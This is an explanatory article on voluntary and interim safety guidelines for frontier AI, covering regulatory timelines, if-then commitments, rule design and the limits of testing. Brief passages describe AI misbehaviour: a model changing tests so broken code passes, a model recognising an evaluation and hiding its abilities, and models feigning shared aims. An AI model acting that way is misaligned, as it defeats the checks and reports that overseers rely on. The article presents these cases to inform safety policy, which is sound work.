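# Interim safety guidelines for AI development before comprehensive regulation

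## What are interim safety guidelines, and why do AI developers work under them?

Interim safety guidelines set out how to develop artificial intelligence safely while knowledge or law is incomplete. Governments, AI companies, standards bodies and researchers write them, and expect to revise or replace them. Most concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as the large language models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Most are also voluntary, so a developer that ignores one risks criticism but not a fine.

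Developers work under interim guidelines because settled law covers only part of what they do. The European Union has a broad AI law, but some of it will not apply until 2028. The United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, has no comprehensive federal AI law. The companies keep training and releasing models in the meantime, so they need some agreed idea of what careful work involves.

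### Guidelines, commitments, standards and laws

The same requirement, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, can appear in a guideline, a company's promise, a technical standard or a statute. In practice, these differ in who has agreed to the requirement and what happens to a developer that does not comply.

A guideline is advice. For example, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed that frontier developers assess a model's risks, let outside experts examine it, base release decisions on the results, and keep monitoring the model after release. Its 24 authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, called these practices "safety standards", but no law required any developer to follow them.

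A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a developer makes without being legally required to. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) signed an accord with US President Donald Trump, formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signers promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* noted that it is not legally enforceable. In December the six companies set deadlines. Each is to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026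 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

A technical standard is a specification agreed by a standards body, usually detailed enough for an outsider to check whether an organisation meets it. In October 2026 Europe's standards bodies published one on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. It is a harmonised standard, so following it is voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal lists it, regulators presume that companies that follow it comply with the matching parts of the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, says that the other standards for the Act are still in development.

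The EU's AI Act binds companies whether or not they agree with it, and it carries penalties. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine practices that the law bans outright, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images from the internet to build facial recognition databases.

A guideline is interim if it fills a gap that its drafters expect something else to fill later. The White House accord qualifies because its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps", that is, to turn voluntary practice into legal duty. The AI Pact also qualifies, since the European Commission uses it to invite companies to meet the AI Act's key obligations voluntarily during the transition to the new rules. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models serves in place of harmonised standards that the Commission has not yet requested. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices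 are not interim in this sense, because they explain bans that already apply. Some rules called interim are binding, such as China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI.

### The stages of building a frontier model

Guidelines attach to particular moments in a model's development, and it helps to know what those are.

Development starts with pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. This training produces surprisingly broad abilities and uses most of the data and a great deal of computing power. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that developers of frontier models assess risks before pretraining begins and avoid large jumps in capability from one generation to the next. They suggested looking first at the amount of computation to decide which training runs need such care. In 2023 they cited 10<sup>26</sup>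 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) as a figure that perhaps no model had yet reached. Rule-makers have since widely used compute thresholds like this one, which are amounts of training computation above which a rule applies.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The typical fault at this stage is reward hacking, in which the model scores well in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a model asked to fix a program might change the tests so that the broken program passes. A guideline for this stage may therefore be to read samples of high-scoring attempts and look for such shortcuts before training further on those attempts.

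Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and developers run them both during and after training. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, and for controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its developer intends. They also wanted outside experts to take part. However, a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to test them all.

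A developer's staff often use a model before the public does. Rules on release do not cover this internal deployment. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the Centre for Future Generations think tank, points out that a model that fails its safety tests still exists inside the company, where someone may steal it or release it by accident. An obvious guideline is that the developer should protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy.

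For release, the guidelines mainly call for a fixed procedure that ties the decision to the test results. The outcome can range from unrestricted release, through release with safeguards, to no release. Safeguards are measures that make misuse, theft or misbehaviour less likely or less harmful, such as extra training to refuse dangerous requests.

After release, monitoring continues for as long as people use the model. Anderljung and colleagues asked developers to repeat the risk assessment whenever they learn significant new information, because a model can become more capable after it is tested. Users find better ways to prompt it, developers connect it to search engines and other tools, and customers fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. CFG cites research in which removing a model's safety training through fine-tuning could cost as little as $200.

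Companies follow this sequence less neatly in practice. CFG also argues that AI agents that keep learning while they work would undermine evaluations that assume training has finished. A guideline that required only one test on one date would miss much of what happens to such a system.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Writing comprehensive rules from the start is difficult, and the standard explanation comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, who worked in the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston. While a technology is young, people can still change its course cheaply, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, the technology is in wide use, and companies, customers and other industries have arranged themselves around it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

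The abilities of frontier models are hard to predict. Their average error falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but Anderljung and colleagues point to some abilities that seemed to improve suddenly, including modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Users discovered only after release that telling a model to reason step by step made it much better at some problems. Anyone drafting rules before that discovery would have underestimated what the models could do.

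The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, with risk categories that depended largely on what people would use a system for. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and the Council and the Parliament then had to add a chapter on general-purpose models, which have no single use.

Waiting to regulate AI can make some problems harder to fix. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites, against Meta's terms. Regulators cannot recall those copies with a later rule. Investment also makes the industry's practices harder to change. According to NPR's report on the White House accord, companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other infrastructure, which is lifting the US economy and the stock market. On the day of the signing Trump promised that he would "never stifle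 the growth" of the technology. In 2020 a government might have changed the industry's practices with little economic risk, but now it would be intervening in one of the main supports of its economy.

### Guidelines first, or law at once?

Guidelines are one answer to the dilemma. Whoever writes them can revise them without a vote in parliament, so a mistake does less harm. Developers can also try out a practice before it becomes compulsory, and legislators can then copy what worked.

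Something like this has happened in the United States. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared six state bills with the EU's Code of Practice, the company commitments made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine would have developers write and publish a safety framework, assess their models' risks and reduce them. The bills that stayed close to industry practice became law. California's more demanding S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, was vetoed. Legislators may have learned from industry practice, or they may have passed what companies would accept. The CSIS comparison cannot separate these explanations, because the companies helped to shape the bills.

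The argument for legislating immediately starts with companies' incentives. A developer that releases an unsafe model bears only part of the harm, and one that stops to test may fall behind a rival. CFG gives the example of a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 after engineers disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car look overcautious next to its competitors. Advice does little against such pressure. Anderljung and colleagues, a group that included developers' own staff, called industry self-regulation "an important first step" but thought it unlikely to be enough.

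They named three things that frontier regulation would need:

- a process for setting safety standards and updating them quickly as the technology changes;
- visibility for regulators, through registration, reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers;
- a way to secure compliance, such as an authority that can punish violations, or a licence that a developer must hold before it deploys a model or perhaps even trains one.

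These measures do not all require the same foresight. A regulator can require a developer to report what it is training and its test results without knowing which abilities will prove dangerous. Collingridge's problem is therefore a weak objection to early reporting duties, but a much stronger one to early bans and detailed technical limits. The objection is also somewhat weaker if the statute sets out only the duty and leaves the technical content to standards that experts can revise, which is roughly the design Anderljung and colleagues had in mind.

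CFG goes further, proposing that governments decide in advance which systems are too risky to build. This requires more foresight than any other proposal here. The essay responds that waiting for evidence may mean waiting until the dangerous system exists, because some abilities show up only after release and a capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. This argument is weaker if the first serious harm is likely to be small enough to learn from, but nobody has shown that it will be.

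Not knowing the risks is a weaker excuse for the lack of comprehensive regulation than it used to be. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which CSIS describes as reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. The White House briefly considered government review of such models before release, then settled on a voluntary scheme in June. Officials had been told about the danger, at least on hacking, but had not agreed on regulation. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes the lack of consensus partly to Trump's continued opposition to regulation.

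### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act is taking effect in stages. Its first bans applied from February 2025, its chapter on general-purpose models from August 2025, and most of its other rules from August 2026, when enforcement began. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, will follow in December 2027 and August 2028. They were postponed in 2026, which the European Parliament attributes partly to missing standards. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticised the postponement as merely buying time. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier developers. California's is in force, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. Congress has passed no comprehensive statute. As of mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the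 floor of the House of Representatives (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). There is no binding global framework either. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop one within a year and to set up independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). His call obliges no state to act, and he leaves office at the end of December.

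## What properties should provisional guidelines have?

Until legislation arrives, a developer's conduct depends partly on how carefully the guidelines it follows were drafted. A good guideline is specific enough for a reader to predict a decision from it, and an outsider can check whether the developer complied. It states what triggers it and the procedure for revising it. Its requirements are proportionate to the risk, and developers can meet them with existing methods. Legislators could also turn it into law.

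These properties partly conflict. A precise test is easy to check but soon goes out of date, and making a guideline easier to revise also makes it easier to weaken.

### What goes wrong without each property

A provisional guideline should be specific enough that two people who see the same test results would reach the same decision. A vague guideline permits almost any decision. If a company promises to release only models that are "safe and secure", an employee who wants to delay a launch and a manager who wants to go ahead can both cite the promise.

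Outsiders cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one unless they can check compliance. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that outsiders often cannot compare or audit companies' capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that trigger stated safeguards. A company can therefore release a model quickly and still claim that its commitments resemble its competitors'. When one company adopts weaker thresholds, the others come under pressure to match it.

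A guideline should name the event that triggers it. Otherwise it is unclear when the duty begins, and a busy developer can keep putting it off. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a promise people might have made in 2020 to pause AI development if a model showed what looked like deception or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, and development has continued. The promise was hypothetical, so no one broke it, but people who name no trigger in advance can get used to each new warning sign as it appears.

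Proportionate guidelines require stricter precautions for greater dangers. Otherwise, they burden harmless systems or leave dangerous ones with too little protection. Laboratories that study viruses use four biosafety levels, with the strictest for the deadliest viruses. Carmakers rate each electronic component by how bad a failure would be, how likely it is to cause an accident, and how easily the driver could avoid one. Brakes therefore need more safety work than warning lights. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI website by a member of a European standards working group, explains why the carmakers' method works poorly for large language models. Nobody knows everything a model can do, so the severity of a failure is hard to estimate, and a model has few separate parts to rate one at a time.

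The same essay shows why feasibility matters. Its author would require models to be interpretable, boundable and corrigible, meaning that people can predict a model's behaviour from its internal states, guarantee limits on how badly it fails, and always shut it down or change its objective. The author admits that these criteria "may seem unrealistic now", and wants no further model development until developers meet them. This is a coherent argument for a ban, but the criteria would achieve little as a voluntary guideline, because a company that could not meet them would probably ignore them and keep working.

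Without a stated revision procedure, a guideline either becomes obsolete or changes whenever the company finds it inconvenient. In 2026 Anthropic issued version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks. The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic argued that, given the competition, following that principle blindly would not make the world safer. A revision procedure cannot prevent such a change, but it can settle who may make it, how much notice they must give and whether they must publish their reasons.

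Finally, legislators should be able to convert a provisional guideline into law. Otherwise, they have to start again and may lose what developers learned by using it. A guideline written around one company's job titles and internal tests is hard to apply to its competitors. Anthropic (2026) wants risk governance to be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", and it has had some success with the last of these. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that 11 other companies adopted similar policies after Anthropic published the first, and that such policies served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for state laws in California and New York.

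### Principles and rules

Scholars of regulation have long asked how specific guidelines should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this question to frontier AI. A rule requires or forbids a particular behaviour, such as "do not drive faster than 70 miles per hour". A principle states an aim and leaves the means open, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". For AI, a rule might require developers to evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities before release, and a principle might be that frontier systems should be safe and secure.

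Rules are easier to check and cheaper to enforce than principles, and companies know in advance what they must do. However, the drafters need to know which behaviour is right. If they guess wrong, the rule covers harmless cases or misses dangerous ones. A principle can still apply when the technology changes, and it lets companies invent better safety measures. But compliance with a principle is harder to judge, and some of the responsibility moves from the policymaker to the company.

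Schuett and colleagues treat the choice as a spectrum and make it separately for each requirement. They use four questions to set the greatest specificity that a requirement can bear:

- How well do people understand the risks?
- Is it clear which behaviour would reduce them?
- How important is legal certainty?
- How far do the companies' incentives match the regulator's aim?

The legislature, a regulator or a standards body could fill in the details. The right choice depends on each body's expertise, its incentives, how quickly it can update a text, and whether the bodies above it can oversee its work. Legislation is normally the most abstract of the three levels, and voluntary standards are the most specific.

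They tried the method on nine safety practices that the UK government published before its AI Safety Summit in 2023. One was responsible capability scaling, in which a developer sets capability thresholds and commits to safeguards for each. For this practice they recommended an abstract requirement, because experts disagreed about which safeguards suit which capabilities. They thought none of the three bodies knew enough to write the details, since most of the expertise was inside the companies. A regulator should therefore start by overseeing the policies that companies write for themselves. The law could still be at least as specific as the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024.

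They recommended much more specific requirements for reporting to governments and the public, because regulators already know roughly what information they need and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. Their security recommendations fell in between, because protecting a model from theft depends on many technical details and some AI-specific attacks are poorly understood, but national security experts know a great deal about defending valuable secrets.

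Schuett and colleagues advise starting mostly with principles, having regulators and independent third parties watch closely how companies apply them, and adding rules as good practice emerges. This advice assumes that risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them. It also assumes that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, that regulators lack expertise and information, that regulators can judge a company's practice better than they can write detailed rules, and that large developers can cope with legal uncertainty. If any of these seven assumptions is wrong, Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better.

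This advice suits voluntary guidelines less well than it suits law, because it depends on close oversight. "Keep risks acceptable" is a demanding standard when a regulator can inspect a developer and order changes, but it hardly constrains a developer who alone decides what it means. A voluntary guideline therefore needs to be more precise than a statute on the same subject, even though its writers know no more about the risks.

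### If-then commitments

Guidelines can be precise without imposing costly safeguards on every model by using if-then commitments: if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place before Z, such as the model's release. If the safeguard is not ready, the developer delays deployment and, if necessary, development. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) is a primer on the idea by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop it in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

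Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the capability threshold if its advice can give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has no relevant expertise, but probably has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

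This form of commitment appeals to people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. Those who expect dangerous capabilities soon can expect safeguards soon, while those who think they will never arrive can expect to pay for little more than testing. The commitment also helps a company's security team plan, because if managers expect a model to reach the threshold in two years, the team knows when its defences must be ready.

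Measuring the capability is the hard part. In the ideal experiment, novices would try to make and release a real weapon with the model's help, but nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can instead set a harmless laboratory task that is difficult in similar ways, but this is slow and expensive. When Karnofsky wrote, most developers used simpler tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may have memorised similar questions or may really be dangerous. A weak result can also mislead if the testers failed to get the model's best performance.

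Developers can allow for this uncertainty with a buffer, by adding the safeguards when tests suggest that a model is getting close to a threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold.

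If-then commitments suit sudden, severe harms better than harms that build up through many small incidents, and they require someone to anticipate the danger. Competition is another difficulty. Karnofsky suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause that lets a developer stop complying if a rival with no such commitment is close to building a more capable model. The clause makes the commitment easier to accept but much harder to rely on. In a discussion under his later post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky said he had always expected the idea to work mainly through government policy. A reader replied that "if needed, we will delay" would be a strange phrase if the delay depended on what other groups did.

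In the same post, Karnofsky recalled that one original goal of specific commitments was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, because falling short of their own published standard would embarrass them. By 2026, according to Zvi, he had come to see that strategy as a mistake and preferred aspirational goals. His experience deserves weight, although he was by then advocating changes that relaxed Anthropic's own obligations.

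### Planned adaptation

While an if-then commitment prepares for changes in the models, planned adaptation is meant for changes in what people know about the risks. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) sets two requirements for it: a prior commitment to re-evaluate a policy from scratch, and a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review. In the version that IRGC's *Planned Adaptive Regulation* (2018) describes, the regulation itself contains the plan for review and revision.

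US agencies rarely gather evidence about their old rules and then revise them in response. McCray and colleagues examined 32 US government initiatives that supposedly reviewed old rules, and found only five that did both. Six others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any of those reviews had taken place. Some agencies changed rules without gathering evidence, while others gathered evidence but left the rules unchanged. The highway safety agency, for instance, produced a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where the agency had used these studies to adjust a rule.

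The most developed programme sets limits on air pollution. In 1977 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review the science behind each limit every five years. The agency has often missed the deadline, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits. Still, the reviews changed policy. The early limits on airborne particles covered all sizes because officials worried about visible smoke. Later studies linked illness mainly to the smallest particles, so the agency moved its limit to those under 10 micrometres and then added one for those under 2.5.

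A review can also follow an event. After each civil aviation accident, the National Transportation Safety Board sends investigators to find the cause and recommends changes. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 aircraft and critics accused the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations. The authorities have since adopted more than 80% of its over 10,000 recommendations.

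In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who change the rule. At an AI company, this would mean that the team judging whether a test still works does not report to the managers who want to launch the model. A scheduled review also gives researchers and funders a reason to produce evidence in time for it. However, planned reviews make rules less stable, which makes it harder for companies to plan, and a regulator may struggle to enforce a rule that it might soon relax. Agencies have therefore shown little enthusiasm for planned adaptation, and in the prominent cases the pressure came from outside them. A company that schedules its own reviews has no outside body like Congress to make it carry them out.

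### Rewriting a vague promise

Suppose a developer has promised to "test models appropriately before release." Six additions turn this promise into a usable guideline, and each reduces the developer's freedom. The numbers are illustrative.

The first addition is a trigger. The developer could promise to test every model that takes more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. It would then have to test large models even when its staff are sure they are harmless, but not a smaller model that is dangerous.

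The guideline also needs to define the test. It might use Karnofsky's laboratory study, in which some novices use the model and others have only a search engine. If the novices with the model do much better, the developer can release it only after an outside team has tried and failed to extract dangerous help from it. Defining the test is probably the addition with the most serious drawbacks. The developer cannot switch at once to a better method that its researchers discover, and a result just below the threshold permits release even if the staff are worried.

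Someone must then decide whether the results meet the condition. If the head of safety decides and nobody can overrule the decision, the chief executive cannot weigh a borderline result against a missed launch. OpenAI's arrangement is looser, according to the passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). An internal safety group can find safeguards inadequate and recommend better ones, and it has discretion over when to request deeper tests. This lets OpenAI adapt to unusual cases, but an outsider who knows the test results cannot predict the decision.

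A deadline stops the developer from finishing the tests after it has announced the launch. It also delays the developer when competitors may not be waiting. Anthropic is trying out a deadline for internal use. For the first 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the trial as a step towards a longer legal waiting period. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), sets out principles for legislation, and InfoQ puts the proposed initial wait at 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. Amodei thinks that even 14 days would prevent a new model from immediately helping to improve its successor. The shorter voluntary period suggests that a company will accept much less delay when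 its rivals face none.

A developer that keeps a public record can no longer make exceptions quietly. It may also have to disclose embarrassing results, and it needs to leave out details that would help an attacker. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is an example of such a record. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method that finds ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It published a target date of 1 January 2027 and the comparison it would use, and later reported meeting the goal on 6 October. Readers can check the dates, but Anthropic judged the result itself.

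The last addition is a revision rule, with fixed reviews and a notice period for changes. The developer may have to keep using a flawed test for a few weeks, but it cannot loosen the test to let a particular launch go ahead. OpenAI's framework shows the need for such a rule. The company promised to "halt further development" of a model at its highest risk level until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, so readers could not tell whether the promise would still apply when it was needed.

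The full guideline now reads:

> If a model takes more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, we will study whether it helps people without biology training complete a harmless laboratory task that resembles the hardest steps in making a biological weapon. If people with the model succeed at least 10 percentage points more often than people with only a search engine, we will not release it until an outside team has spent 200 hours trying to get such help from it and failed. The head of safety decides whether the model meets these conditions, and nobody can overrule that decision. We will finish the study at least 30 days before release, and publish a summary of the results and the decision by the release date. We will review this guideline every six months and after any serious incident. Changes take effect 60 days after we publish them with our reasons, and never apply to a model already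 in testing.

### Do developers want more precise guidance?

The best evidence here concerns downstream developers, who build products on models that other organisations trained. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) analysed interviews with 16 of these developers and based a survey on the themes. They recruited 130 people through the online platform Prolific and kept 86 after screening for experience and attention. They also compared the developers' concerns with 874 incidents from a public AI incident database.

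Seventy-nine percent of survey respondents agreed that vague or absent guidelines hinder their efforts to mitigate failures. One interviewee described a ban on any "untrusted third-party library". Nobody had clearly defined "untrusted", so the team sometimes had to decide for itself.

The figure is less striking given that respondents agreed with almost every difficulty on the list, including the opacity of models (87%), gaps in their own technical knowledge (86%) and a shortage of staff (83%). The problem with guidelines ranked ninth out of eleven by average score. Respondents were also describing their own work, and few of them built safety-critical systems. Clearer guidance would probably help such teams, but many would still lack the people and tests to follow it.

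### Checklists and premature rules

Schuett and colleagues warn that companies may treat precise rules as checklists, ticking the boxes or exploiting loopholes. They cite Volkswagen, which designed diesel cars to pass emissions tests that they would have failed on the road. Gao and colleagues accept safety engineers' warning that a checklist cannot replace a proper analysis of hazards, but they still recommend checklists for small companies and open-source projects, as a "transitional tool" where no formal safety process exists.

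That reply is persuasive for a team that would otherwise do nothing. It is much weaker for a frontier developer, whose experts might stop looking for dangers once a model has passed the required test. One remedy is to keep the test as a requirement but also let the head of safety block a model that passed, for any reason given in writing. This would make decisions harder to predict, but it could only make them more cautious.

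Another objection is that early rules lock in immature practice. This happened to some extent with nuclear power in the United States. Regulators began with detailed requirements, which critics considered too burdensome even though they did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The regulator did not start moving towards broader principles until the 1990s. Rules on testing AI could become outdated sooner, since Schuett and colleagues in 2024 described evaluating dangerous capabilities as "more art than science".

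Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, replied that companies should develop risk management as they develop products, releasing early versions and improving them, because he thought waiting for mature methods would be too slow. This works only if companies make the improvements, and the US agencies that McCray and colleagues studied often did not carry out the reviews they had promised.

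AI companies have had less trouble revising their guidelines. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023 and the third in 2026, and dropped some of its strictest commitments between them. The greater danger with a company's own guidelines is therefore that the company will remove the parts it finds most burdensome. Lock-in is a more serious worry once a legislature copies a particular test into a statute.

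## Does good engineering practice make AI systems safer?

Many guidelines set requirements for how developers work rather than how their models must behave, such as code review, repeated testing, gradual releases and careful record-keeping. Software engineers have used these practices for decades, so the requirements are easy to write and an outsider can check them. Management-system standards, which cover how an organisation runs its processes, are also based on the assumption that good practice leads to safe products.

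Good engineering practice probably makes AI systems safer, mainly because it helps developers notice and undo mistakes. However, there is little direct evidence for this, and researchers have rarely measured how much safety any one practice adds. A company can also follow good practice throughout and still build a system with the wrong goal.

### How practice could reduce harm

Suppose an AI company runs a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. Customers complain that it also blocks chemistry homework, so an engineer loosens it. By mistake, the new version does not check requests written in Portuguese.

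Good practice might prevent this defect. If the company reviews changes, a second engineer reads the new code before it takes effect and may ask whether anyone tried it in other languages. Separation of duties means the engineer who wrote the change cannot also approve and release it, which guards against sabotage as well as carelessness.

If the reviewer misses the mistake, the company can still catch it early with regression tests, which engineers rerun after every change to check that what worked before still works. A single test with a dangerous request in Portuguese would be enough to catch this mistake. The company might also notice through monitoring after release that the filter has suddenly stopped blocking anything in Portuguese.

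Other practices limit the damage. In a staged release, the company gives the new version to a few users first. If the mistake causes harm once in 10,000 uses, a billion uses would produce about 100,000 harmful answers, but a first stage of 100,000 uses would produce about ten, which may be enough for someone to notice. The company can then return to the previous version, known as rollback, which stops the harm within minutes. A staged release is much less useful against rarer faults. If the harm occurs once in a million uses, the first stage has only about a one-in-ten chance of showing it. Rollback cannot recover weights that someone has stolen or that the company has published.

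Finally, good practice lets the company know what it has built. Version control records each change, who made it and when. For an AI system, the record needs to cover the training data, the scoring procedure, the weights and the standing instructions to the model, as well as the code. Without this record, the company may test one version and release another, and after an accident nobody can find the change responsible.

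This is only a plausible explanation of how good engineering practice might make AI systems safer. A reviewer can approve changes without reading them, and a team can ignore its monitoring. Testing the finished system and counting its failures would be more convincing.

### Why testing alone cannot settle safety

Counting failures works badly for rare ones. Let *p* be the chance that a system fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set that chance to 5%:

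(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such tests would show no failures.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000,000 |
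| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 |

A developer therefore needs about three million trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million, and that rate still allows about 1,000 failures in a billion uses. A single failure during the test raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer would need about 4.7 million trials to support the same claim.

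Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument about safety-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

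Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* using Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that changes with evidence. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program, then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give only even odds that it will last another 1,000. Believing that it will typically run for a billion hours without failing would require either watching it for a billion hours or having very good reasons to trust it beforehand.

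Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the common ones appear first. In test data from one command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total running time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free trials of the old version do not automatically count as evidence for the repaired one. This is a particular problem for AI developers, since further training can change behaviour they did not mean to change.

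Three million trials may no longer sound like many, because a developer can have computers put millions of short questions to a chatbot. Millions of trials of an agent that works for hours would still be expensive. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later agreed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheaper computing had made very long tests feasible for conventional software. Other doubts then matter more, such as whether the procedure for judging the results is reliable. If it misses half of a chatbot's harmful answers, the upper bound doubles. If it always misses a certain kind of harm, clean trials provide no evidence about that kind, however many there are.

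Test inputs also differ from real use. A program's failure rate depends on the environment it runs in, and in 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. A chatbot's users ask things that its testers never imagined. The tests may not be independent either, because a thousand rewordings of one question provide much less information than a thousand different questions. Attackers also search for inputs that cause failures and share them, so a failure that ordinary users meet once in a million uses may become one that anyone can repeat at will.

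### What process evidence and safety cases add

According to Littlewood and Strigini, the guidance for certifying airliner software described good practice and documentation instead of setting a numerical limit on software errors, because its drafters did not trust the available methods of estimating them. The two researchers objected that this amounted to requiring a very low failure rate and then certifying the software by a method that could not demonstrate it.

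A developer's record of building safe systems is limited evidence that its next system will be safe. Suppose a company has used the same method to build *n* systems, all of which turned out to be safe enough. Someone who began with no opinion of the method should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next system will fall short. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the next system resembles the previous ones, and each generation of frontier models has new abilities. A good record combined with a long test without failures justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

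Process evidence is more useful for showing that test results can be trusted. A good test result is worth little unless records show that the company released the same model with the same safeguards. It is also worth less if the people who wanted to launch the model chose the questions or graded the answers. Version control addresses the first problem, and separation of duties addresses the second.

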